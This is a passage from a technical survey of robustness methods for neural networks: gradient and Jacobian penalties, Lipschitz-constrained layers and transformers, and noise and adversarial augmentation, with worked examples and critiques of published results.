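For example, let J be a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, so that ‖J‖²_F = 10. If v makes an angle t with the first axis, then ‖vᵀJ‖² = 9 cos²t + sin²t, which averages 5. Multiplying by C = 2 recovers the exact value, 10, but a single draw can give any value from 2 to 18. These errors partly cancel across a batch of training examples. Hoffman and colleagues found that, with batches of 100, one projection per example produced almost the same network as the exact penalty.

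Hoffman and colleagues include the factor C in their algorithm but omit it from one printed formula. Without it, the same λ gives a penalty 10 times weaker on MNIST and 1,000 times weaker on ImageNet. Varga and colleagues, who had already used random projections, also tried drawing each entry of v from a standard normal distribution without rescaling the vector. The average of vvᵀ is then the identity, so the factor C is unnecessary.

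On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Weight decay alone lowered the norm to 4.6, with an accuracy of 99.2%. They take the smaller norm as a sign that the decision boundaries have moved away from the data, although dividing every score by 30 would shrink the norm just as much without changing any predictions. Their tests on altered images are better evidence, because the penalised network withstood random noise and adversarial attacks better than the others.

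### Replacing the second derivative with a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives altogether. They compute the input gradient g, divide it by its length to get a direction d, and take a small step h along d. The penalty is then

λ/2 · ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²,

which approximates λ/2 · ‖g‖². During the update of the weights they treat d as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

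Treating d as a constant introduces no error in the limit of small steps. The length of the gradient equals d · g, and because d always has length 1, a small change in d is at right angles to g and doesn't affect the product to first order. If the perturbation is limited separately at each pixel, one can replace d with the signs of g's entries, scaled to length 1, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of those entries.

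A finite difference also includes some of the curvature between x and x + hd, so penalising it affects ω to some extent as well as the gradient. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01, and found the method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

| Method | Network and data | Time relative to normal training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | LeNet, MNIST | 1.3 | Hoffman and colleagues |
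| Random projection | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 2 | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Finite difference | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | Finlay and Oberman |
| Finite difference | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.6 to 1.7 | Finlay and Oberman |
| Double backpropagation | Swin transformer, ImageNet | 2.5 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps | Swin transformer, ImageNet | 3.9 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
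| Adversarial training, 7 steps | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 to 5.9 | Finlay and Oberman |

The gradient penalty saved time on CIFAR-10 but gave somewhat less robustness than adversarial training. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the undefended network misclassified 98.9% of images, compared with 58.7% for the best network with a gradient penalty and 46.0% for the best adversarially trained network.

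### Where to sample the penalty

All these methods measure the slope at particular points, and most measure it at the training inputs. Suppose the training data are x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and the network has learned

f(x) = sigmoid(100(x − 0.5)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))).

This function is almost flat at both data points, with a slope of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, but its slope at x = 0.5 is 25. A penalty on the squared slope at the data points is therefore practically zero. The straight line f(x) = x fits equally well but has a penalty of 1, so minimising the penalty selects the steep step over the line.

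Adding noise to the data points before measuring the slope helps only if the noisy points reach the step. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the sigmoid's average squared slope is still only about 0.0003. With 0.25 it is about 3.6, so the penalty is now lower for the line. Interpolation, which samples uniformly along the segment between the two data points, gives 16.7 for the sigmoid. The line's average is still 1, the lowest possible for any function that rises from 0 to 1 over the segment.

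Training on noisy inputs with their original labels also acts as a gradient penalty, but in high dimensions the noise is even less likely to reach the region between two images. If two CIFAR images are 10 apart, the midpoint lies 5 away in one specific direction. The pixel noise considered earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.1, typically moves an image by only 0.1 in any one direction. Interpolation does reach the midpoint, which is why Wasserstein GANs compute their gradient penalty at points between real and generated images. But a blend of two photographs rarely resembles an image the classifier will see in use. An image taken in fog need not lie between two clear training images, or close to either.

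One can also evaluate the penalty at unlabelled inputs, such as images from the new hospital or camera. A Jacobian penalty allows this because, unlike a loss-gradient penalty, it doesn't need a label. Varga and colleagues suggested using unlabelled inputs but did not test the idea.

Penalising the largest sampled gradient instead of the average can still leave much steeper slopes away from the sampled points. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) use the largest gradient in a batch to estimate the Lipschitz constant, but warn that the largest gradient at the training points can grossly underestimate the true constant. In their sigmoid example, the largest slope at the data is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, while the true constant is 25.

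Varga and colleagues argue that ordinary training rarely finds such step functions. They trained a small ReLU network on 100 noisy samples of sin(5x) between −1 and 1, with a penalty only at the training points. The learned function became smoother everywhere, and at the best penalty strength, test error fell by a factor of 10. The network could represent steps, because it learned them when each training point had a close neighbour with the same label. A very strong penalty produced sawtooth shapes and a much larger error.

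This is encouraging, but the 100 points were on average only 0.02 apart, so the penalty acted close to every test input. Under a distribution shift, the test inputs may be much further from the training data, and the experiment gives little evidence about the slope there.

### Penalising only some directions

A full Jacobian penalty discourages sensitivity to every change in the input, including changes that should alter the answer. An early alternative, TangentProp, penalises sensitivity only along chosen directions. To make a digit classifier insensitive to small rotations, for example, TangentProp penalises the rate at which the output changes as the image rotates.

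The same idea could help with shortcuts such as the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images. If one could find the direction that represents ink, penalising the change in the score along it would target the shortcut itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* analyses a linear example in which v is the shortcut direction. Five ways of measuring reliance on the shortcut all reduce to a constant times (w · v)², so penalising any of them gives the same classifier once one adjusts the penalty strength.

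*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies a penalty to an internal representation that separates different factors of the input. Its analysis yields one penalty on the Jacobian and another on the curvature, both concentrated on the dimensions that carry the shortcut. The curvature penalty is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU classifier, so the method uses GELU, a smooth alternative.

### Smooth activations and the ImageNet result

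For years, gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large image datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the choice of activation function explains much of this gap. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, and penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. This sum is the natural quantity to penalise because an attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can raise the loss, to first order, by at most ε times the sum.

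In the main test, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the gradient penalty classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for normal training. At 1/255, the gradient penalty reached 72.0% and adversarial training 72.5%. On clean images, they reached 77.8% and 77.2% respectively, compared with 84.2% for normal training. The penalised network was trained without any adversarial images.

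One experiment isolated the effect of the activation function by training two versions of the same ResNet-50, one with ReLU and one with GELU, in the same way. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under attack was 6.8% for ReLU and 30.0% for GELU. With adversarial training it was 31.6% and 32.6%, so the activation hardly mattered. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to only 16.9% under the penalty. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear pieces, so gradient descent has no reliable slope to follow when reducing the penalty.

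Even with smooth activations, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, or when the initial learning rate was too high. This may be another reason earlier attempts failed. Finlay and Oberman, however, obtained useful robustness on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks. Their finite difference may have helped, because it compares the loss at two points and so can capture a change in slope between them.

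Properties of the gradient other than its length also matter. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in the image, without penalising gradient length, and its accuracy under attack was 35.0%. All of these figures measure adversarial robustness, which does not reliably predict accuracy under natural shifts.

### Penalising each layer

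Two papers from 2026 penalise derivatives inside the network. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, compute the Jacobian of every layer's output with respect to the original input. They start from the input and multiply by each layer's own Jacobian in turn, then penalise the squared Frobenius norms of all the resulting Jacobians. This avoids double backpropagation, but carrying the full matrix forward takes about as much computation as one forward pass per input coordinate, or 784 passes for an MNIST image. Martnishn and Anderson give this estimate in one passage, but in another they equate the computation with a single forward pass.

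In their largest ReLU network, the penalty lowered the 99th percentile of the input gradient's length on MNIST from 3.6 to 1.7, and accuracy from 98.0% to 97.2%. They report a 99th percentile of 3.8 with an ordinary input-gradient penalty. But that penalty barely changed the average gradient either, so it was probably too weak for a fair comparison.

The method in Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, is simpler. It adds up the squared Frobenius norms of the layers' own Jacobians, without multiplying them together:

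λ/N · (sum over layers and units of φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Here N is the number of layers, zᵢ is the input to unit i, φ′ is the slope of the activation function at zᵢ, and Wᵢ is the unit's row of weights. With ReLU, φ′ is either 0 or 1, so the penalty amounts to weight decay on the active units.

A layer-wise penalty can be large even when the network as a whole is smooth. In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other's tenfold stretching, the squared Frobenius norm is 2 for the full Jacobian but averages about 100 for the layers' own Jacobians. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that layer-wise penalties restrict a network more than a penalty on the full Jacobian does, and cite earlier work in which layer-wise penalties lowered clean accuracy.

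Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small networks, combining six regularisation methods with four activation functions and eight datasets. Average accuracy was 76.7% with DREG, 76.6% with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), 76.4% with spectral normalisation and 76.3% with no regularisation. DREG's differences from dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant.

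The experiments provide little evidence about distribution shift. The "messy" version of MNIST has wrong labels on 40% of its training images, which is a different problem from a change in the inputs. For text and tabular data, the clean and messy results come from different datasets, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of a shift. Martnishn also cautions against applying the findings to new domains.

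Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori's 2017 paper does not show that Jacobian penalties improve OOD generalisation. Martnishn credits them with showing this, but cites a 2022 title about OOD detection, which is a different task. Varga and colleagues trained on small samples of MNIST, CIFAR and a reduced ImageNet, and tested on ordinary test images from the same datasets. Hoffman and colleagues also note that this work did not fully explore strong distribution shifts. In their own test on a second collection of handwritten digits, the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

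## Lipschitz constraints: building a network with a limited slope

The effect of a gradient penalty depends on the inputs at which one samples the gradient. Lipschitz constraints avoid this dependence by limiting how much each layer of the network can increase the distance between two inputs.

### The product rule

Suppose one layer, f₁, has Lipschitz constant L₁, and the next, f₂, has L₂. For any two inputs,

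‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this for every layer gives the product bound used earlier, in which each linear layer contributes its spectral norm and each ReLU contributes a factor of 1. Luo and colleagues prove a similar rule for sums, so a residual block x + g(x), which adds a layer's input to its output, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g. If no layer's constant exceeds 1, neither does the whole network's, however deep it is. Multiplying the final output by L then allows a slope of up to L.

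A second example of the product being much larger than the true constant will also help to compare the methods below. Let the first layer be diag(2, 0.1), which doubles one coordinate and shrinks the other to a tenth, and let the second be diag(0.1, 2). Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2. A ReLU between them doesn't change either number. The gap grows with depth. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is about a million and the true constant about 10⁻⁷.

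### Limiting each layer

Most methods need the spectral norm of a weight matrix W, which power iteration estimates as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv and rescale it to length 1.
3. Compute v = Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate.

For diag(2, 0.1) and a v with equal coordinates, the estimate is 1.42 at the start and 1.99999 after one round. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough if each round starts from the previous step's v. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a strict guarantee requires a more careful calculation at the end of training.

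For a convolution, the relevant norm is that of the whole map from input image to output image. Some implementations instead use the norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix, which can be smaller. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 has norm 1 when reshaped into a row of nine numbers, but it triples the values of a uniform image.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its estimated norm during the forward pass. It began as a way to stabilise image generators, and researchers also use it for uncertainty estimates. In the example, the layers become diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 1). This lowers the bound to 1 but the true constant to 0.05, so the network is much flatter than the limit requires.

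Projection corrects the weights after each update and leaves the forward pass unchanged. One version rescales the whole matrix if its norm exceeds the limit. Another clips only the singular values above the limit (singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches along its principal directions). With a limit of 1, clipping turns diag(2, 0.1) into diag(1, 0.1), which leaves the small singular value unchanged.

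Orthogonal layers go further and set every singular value to 1, so they preserve all lengths. A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact for the linear layers alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to obtain orthogonality: through the loss, the network or the optimiser.

Parseval networks use the loss, adding the penalty

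(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F.

With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone is one round of the Björck algorithm, which replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four rounds, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999, while a value of 0.05 takes ten rounds to get as close to 1. But during training, the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality, so the penalty keeps them only approximately orthogonal and doesn't strictly limit the slope.

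Building orthogonality into the network avoids this. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust θ freely. In two dimensions the result is a rotation, and training changes its angle. The Cayley transform also produces orthogonal matrices, using a matrix inverse, but Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce any with an eigenvalue of −1.

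| Method | Effect on diag(2, 0.1) | Guarantee for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | moves towards diag(1, 1) | none |
| Spectral normalisation | diag(1, 0.05) | norm of 1, up to the error in the estimate |
| Clipping after each update | diag(1, 0.1) | norm of at most 1, if the clipping is exact |
| Orthogonal layer | diag(1, 1) | all singular values 1, up to numerical error |

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a length-preserving convolution on a single channel, with circular padding, can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore combines plain shifts with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. The optimiser moves these matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation to the matrix exponential, and once per epoch replaces each one with the nearest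 orthogonal matrix.

### Activations that preserve length

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it can shrink a signal that the orthogonal layers preserve. GroupSort avoids this by sorting the values within small groups. Sorting only changes their order, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through the layer.

The function |x| shows the difference between sorting and ReLU activations. An orthogonal first layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2. Sorting this pair in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. With two ReLU units and the same limits on the weights, the best symmetrical result is |x|/2, although the bound on the slope is still 1.

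*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses orthogonal weights with GroupSort applied to pairs of activations. It cites a proof that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Tighter bounds by semidefinite programming

Instead of multiplying separate norms, one can analyse the layers jointly. When the input to a ReLU unit changes by Δv, its output changes by some amount Δφ between 0 and Δv, so Δφ(Δv − Δφ) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x), choose a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit and require

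L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δφ‖² ≥ 2 · (sum over i of tᵢ Δφᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δφᵢ)), with Δv = W₀Δx,

for all possible Δx and Δφ. The right side is never negative for a real network, so the output can change by at most L‖Δx‖.

This requirement is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L that meets it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with standard solvers. In the diagonal example, the weights t = (0.01, 4) give L = 0.2, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

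The drawback is that the computation required grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) compared several ways of training with such bounds. One existing method needed 60 GB of memory for a small CIFAR-10 network. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it needed 117 GB and more than eight hours, and the resulting bound was still 52,546.

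Their own method used 0.24 GB on CIFAR-10 by treating each layer separately, but this brings back the product of spectral norms. They state a theorem that this product equals the joint semidefinite bound. The diagonal example contradicts the theorem, because its joint bound is 0.2 and its product is 4. On CIFAR-10 they report a bound of 13.6, against 35.5 for a competing method that also uses the product. Since the calculation is no tighter, the improvement comes from training a network with smaller norms.

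Checking each layer only within a random subspace saves more time but can miss a single steep direction. If a layer has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 2 and the rest equal to 0.1, a check in a random 50-dimensional subspace will almost certainly wrongly accept a limit of 1. A certificate therefore still requires computing the full spectral norms after training.

### From the margin to a certified radius

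The earlier formula for the certified radius follows from the Lipschitz bound in two steps. The gap between the winning score and any rival is fᵧ(x) − fⱼ(x), which is the output vector multiplied by a vector with entries 1 and −1. That vector has length √2, so the gap has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 L. A perturbation δ can thus reduce the margin m(x) by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while

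‖δ‖ < m(x) / (√2 L).

The calculation needs one forward pass and a known L. For a binary classifier with a single score, the radius is |f(x)| / L. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least a chosen ε.

The usual ε for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14 in Euclidean distance. At this radius, Hu and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet with a two-billion-parameter network whose clean accuracy was 57.0%. A separate network trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for a much smaller earlier network.

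These radii are tiny compared with most real-world changes. Brightening a CIFAR image by one grey level out of 255 moves it by √3072 / 255 ≈ 0.22, which is outside the radius of 0.14. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same change moves it by 1.5, so even a radius of 1 doesn't cover it. The network may well handle such a change correctly, but the certificate doesn't prove that it will.

A larger radius would not solve the problem of a new domain either. An X-ray from another hospital shows a different patient and need not lie near any image from the first hospital. One can still compute a certificate for the new X-ray, but it only guarantees that the prediction is stable, and Brau and colleagues also stress that a stable prediction can be wrong.

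The same limit applies to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with, say, 90% probability. The guarantee requires the test example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which in practice usually means that they come from the same source. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use a Lipschitz bound to enlarge the sets so that the guarantee holds under any perturbation of up to ε. But the unperturbed test example must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples, and images from a new scanner generally aren't.

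### Are constrained networks too weak?

In regression, a Lipschitz limit can make a good fit impossible, as in the earlier example, where no function with a limit of 0.5 could fit the four points. But in classification, only the order of the scores matters. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has a constant of 1 and makes the same predictions. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a limit of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, so it could fit a very complicated decision boundary.

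As in the linear example earlier, dividing the scores by a constant does not make a classifier more robust. The certified radius stays the same, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*. The radius increases only if training produces larger margins relative to L.

How training does this depends heavily on the loss. Béthune and colleagues add a factor τ to the logistic loss used earlier, which becomes

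ln(1 + e^(−τ y f(x))),

and call τ the temperature (elsewhere, the temperature usually divides the scores). Suppose two training examples from opposite classes are 1 apart. With a limit of 1, the scores can differ by at most 1, for example 0.5 and −0.5. Both predictions are then correct, but at τ = 1 the loss is 0.47 on each example, not far below the 0.69 of a score of zero. At τ = 20 it is about 0.00005.

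When τ is very small, the loss is approximately ln 2 − τ y f(x)/2. Raising a correct example's margin from 1 to 1.2 then reduces the loss about as much as moving a misclassified example from −0.1 to 0.1, so training favours a large average margin even if some examples are misclassified. When τ is large, well-classified examples contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

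Béthune and colleagues therefore blame the default τ = 1 for part of the poor accuracy of constrained networks. With a tuned loss, their small convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The underfitting that Rosca and colleagues saw on the two moons dataset may have a similar cause.

Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect on the loss as raising the Lipschitz limit by that factor, so one can tune L instead. Chiron and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits:

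| Limit L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 0.14 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| none | 93.0% | not available | 0.3% |

Raising the limit from 1 to 4 improved all three measures, so the network with the strictest limit was not the most robust. Above 4, clean accuracy rose but robustness fell. At a limit of 128, the certificate covered almost no images at radius 0.14, although about a third withstood the attack at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy can therefore greatly understate how robust a network is.

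LiST chooses L automatically based on the network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. After each epoch, it finds the number T for which dividing the network's scores by T gives the best-calibrated probabilities on held-out data, then replaces L with L/T. T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, which tightens the limit, and below 1 when it is underconfident, which loosens it.

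On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 for starting values between 0.01 and 10. Clean accuracy was 86.6%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 percentage points. Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 34.5% in their main comparison but 25.8% in an ablation that appears to use the same setting. A fixed limit of 4 gave a much higher certified accuracy than either figure, so the best-calibrated limit is not the most robust.

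The selected limit also depends on the data and the training procedure. With only 1,000 training images, it fell to 5.2. LiST calibrates on held-out images from the training distribution, so the selected limit may not be well calibrated after a shift.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average over the sequence. It computes the weights from dot products between the vectors, so the inputs determine both the weights and the values being averaged.

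A small example shows why this makes the slope unlimited. Take three one-dimensional tokens, 0, R and −R, and let the dot products and averages use them directly. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it changes from 0 to a small number δ, its weight on R rises by about Rδ/3 and its weight on −R falls by the same amount. Including the change in the token's own value, the output changes by

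δ (1 + 2R²) / 3.

The slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it keeps growing with R, so no single number can bound it for all inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the Lipschitz constant is finite on a bounded set of inputs. One way to limit attention's slope is therefore to limit the size of its input vectors.

### Training a transformer with an enforced bound

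Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They divided the dot products in attention by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d, and multiplied the output by 1/3. With these changes, an attention layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as long as its input vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.

They also changed the residual connections. The usual form, x + g(x), can double the bound at every layer even if g has a constant of 1. For a network with N layers, they used

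((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

whose constant is at most 1 if that of g is. Finally, they removed the normalisation layers, rescaled the GELU activation so that its slope never exceeds 1, and limited the weight matrices after every update.

Their optimiser, Muon, makes it easier to limit the weights because it adjusts each update so that all its singular values roughly equal the learning rate. A single step can then increase a matrix's spectral norm by no more than the learning rate, so the correction needed after each step is known in advance. AdamW, a more common optimiser, doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates.

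For Muon, they designed a projection called spectral soft capping. It applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value:

σ → σ − ασ³, then σ → σ + ασ³.

With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 shrinks by only 0.0003%. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, because odd powers of a matrix act directly on its singular values. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α, a matrix that starts below the limit stays below it after every Muon step. They don't prove this for AdamW.

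On small networks, Muon achieved lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two simple CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 45% clean accuracy. The one trained with Muon and soft capping had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound also lost accuracy more slowly under attack. The comparison changed the optimiser and the constraint together, so it doesn't separate their effects. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text performed well with a bound below 2.

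The main test used a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text to predict the next token:

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound of the network | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, spectral soft capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
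| 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none, standard transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The network with a bound of 10 predicted about half as many tokens correctly as the standard transformer. Matching the transformer's accuracy took four times as much training data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. For a margin of 10, that bound gives a certified radius on the order of 10⁻²⁶³, which is useless in practice.

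The bound becomes so large because the factors multiply once the weight limit exceeds 1. With a limit of 16, a single block of two linear layers and a rescaled GELU can have a bound of 16² / 1.13, or about 227. The vectors inside the network can also grow, which raises the bound for attention.

The network's actual behaviour was probably much milder than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. It also trained stably without normalisation layers, whereas the same network without weight limits diverged. Limiting the weights therefore helped stabilise training, even though the resulting bound is not useful for assessing robustness.

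### Later work on transformers

Several papers develop this use of weight limits for stable training. *Musec* (2026) found that spectral norms reached 300 to 400 when a language model was trained with plain Muon, but stayed below 10 when the optimiser included spectral clipping. *Muown* (2026) traced this growth in spectral norms in a 500-million-parameter transformer to the largest rows of the weight matrices, and found that fixing the row lengths eliminated it. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that weight constraints can stabilise training in place of normalisation layers.

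Low norms in each layer do not give a useful bound for the whole network, because the bound multiplies them together. Twenty layers with a norm of 9 each give a product of about 10¹⁹, even without accounting for attention.

Another approach is to redesign attention to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe a version that replaces the dot products with negative squared distances, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several vision transformers that use Lipschitz control for certified robustness. As of October 2026, however, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The billion-parameter networks of Hu and colleagues use other design ideas from transformers, but with shifts instead of attention.

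## Perturbing the inputs: noise, adversarial and structured augmentation

Augmentation changes the training inputs rather than the network's layers. Small random changes have nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty but don't require a second backward pass.

### Small noise as a gradient penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this for squared error. Take a network with a single output f, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input coordinate. For a small noise vector ε,

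f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes its curvature. Now subtract the target y, square, and average over the noise. Terms with an odd number of noise factors average to zero, and εᵢεⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. Up to order σ², this leaves

average of (f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) · tr H,

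where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. The noise therefore adds a gradient penalty of strength σ², plus a term that multiplies the residual f(x) − y by the curvature. (Bishop uses half the squared error, which halves everything, and his printed formula has a stray extra factor of ½ on the curvature term.)

We can check the approximation on f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the gradient is 2 and the penalty is therefore 4σ². If the target is 1, the residual is zero and the curvature term vanishes. The exact error under noise is 2ε + ε², and the mean of its square is 4σ² + 3σ⁴. If the target is 5, the curvature term is −8σ², and the exact change in the expected loss is −4σ² + 3σ⁴.

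| σ | Gradient penalty | Exact added loss, target 1 | Exact added loss, target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0403 | −0.0397 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.19 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | −1 |

With target 1, the penalty is almost exact at σ = 0.1 but much too small at σ = 1, because curvature also affects the loss when the noise is large. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) extends the expansion to fourth order, but its coefficient omits a factor of 3 for Gaussian noise and would give 5 instead of 7 at σ = 1. With target 5, noise lowers the loss by raising the average output from 1 to 1 + σ², which is closer to the target, so training with noise favours curvature in this case.

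Bishop argues that one can still drop the curvature term at the end of training. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the average target for that input, so at the minimum the average residual is of order σ² and the curvature term is of order σ⁴. Individual residuals can still be large, but their curvature terms cancel. For example, if half the examples at x = 1 have target 5 and half have target −3, their curvature terms are −8σ² and 8σ². The argument requires small noise, enough data, and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. It does not cover a network that is early in training or underfits. Rifai and colleagues warn that predictions which are too high or too low on average may then encourage very high curvature.

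In experiments on MNIST digits, noise and a Jacobian penalty had almost the same effect, as Bishop's result would suggest. Test error was 1.82% with neither, 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with the penalty and 1.19% with both.

For classification with cross-entropy and a logistic output p, Bishop's penalty is equivalent to

½ σ² p(1 − p) ‖∇s(x)‖²,

where s is the score before the logistic function. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so noise has the same weakness as a loss-gradient penalty. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2, multiplying the weights by 5 lowers the penalty from 1.3σ² to 0.014σ².

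Noise can also influence training where a gradient penalty has no effect. If a ReLU unit is inactive at x and switches on 0.1 away from x, its slope at x is zero, so a penalty there doesn't affect where the unit switches on. Noise with σ = 0.1 crosses the switching point about 16% of the time, so the loss depends on where that point is.

But noise does not necessarily make a function smooth between the training points. Take the earlier dataset with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. Under noise, the function with the lowest squared error is the probability that a noisy input came from x = 1, which is sigmoid((x − 0.5)/σ²). At σ = 0.1, this is the steep function from the discussion of gradient penalties, with a slope of 25 at the midpoint. At σ = 0.25, the midpoint slope is 4, compared with 1 for the straight line.

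### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces the average over random perturbations with a maximum. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the objective is

minimise, over the weights, the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ),

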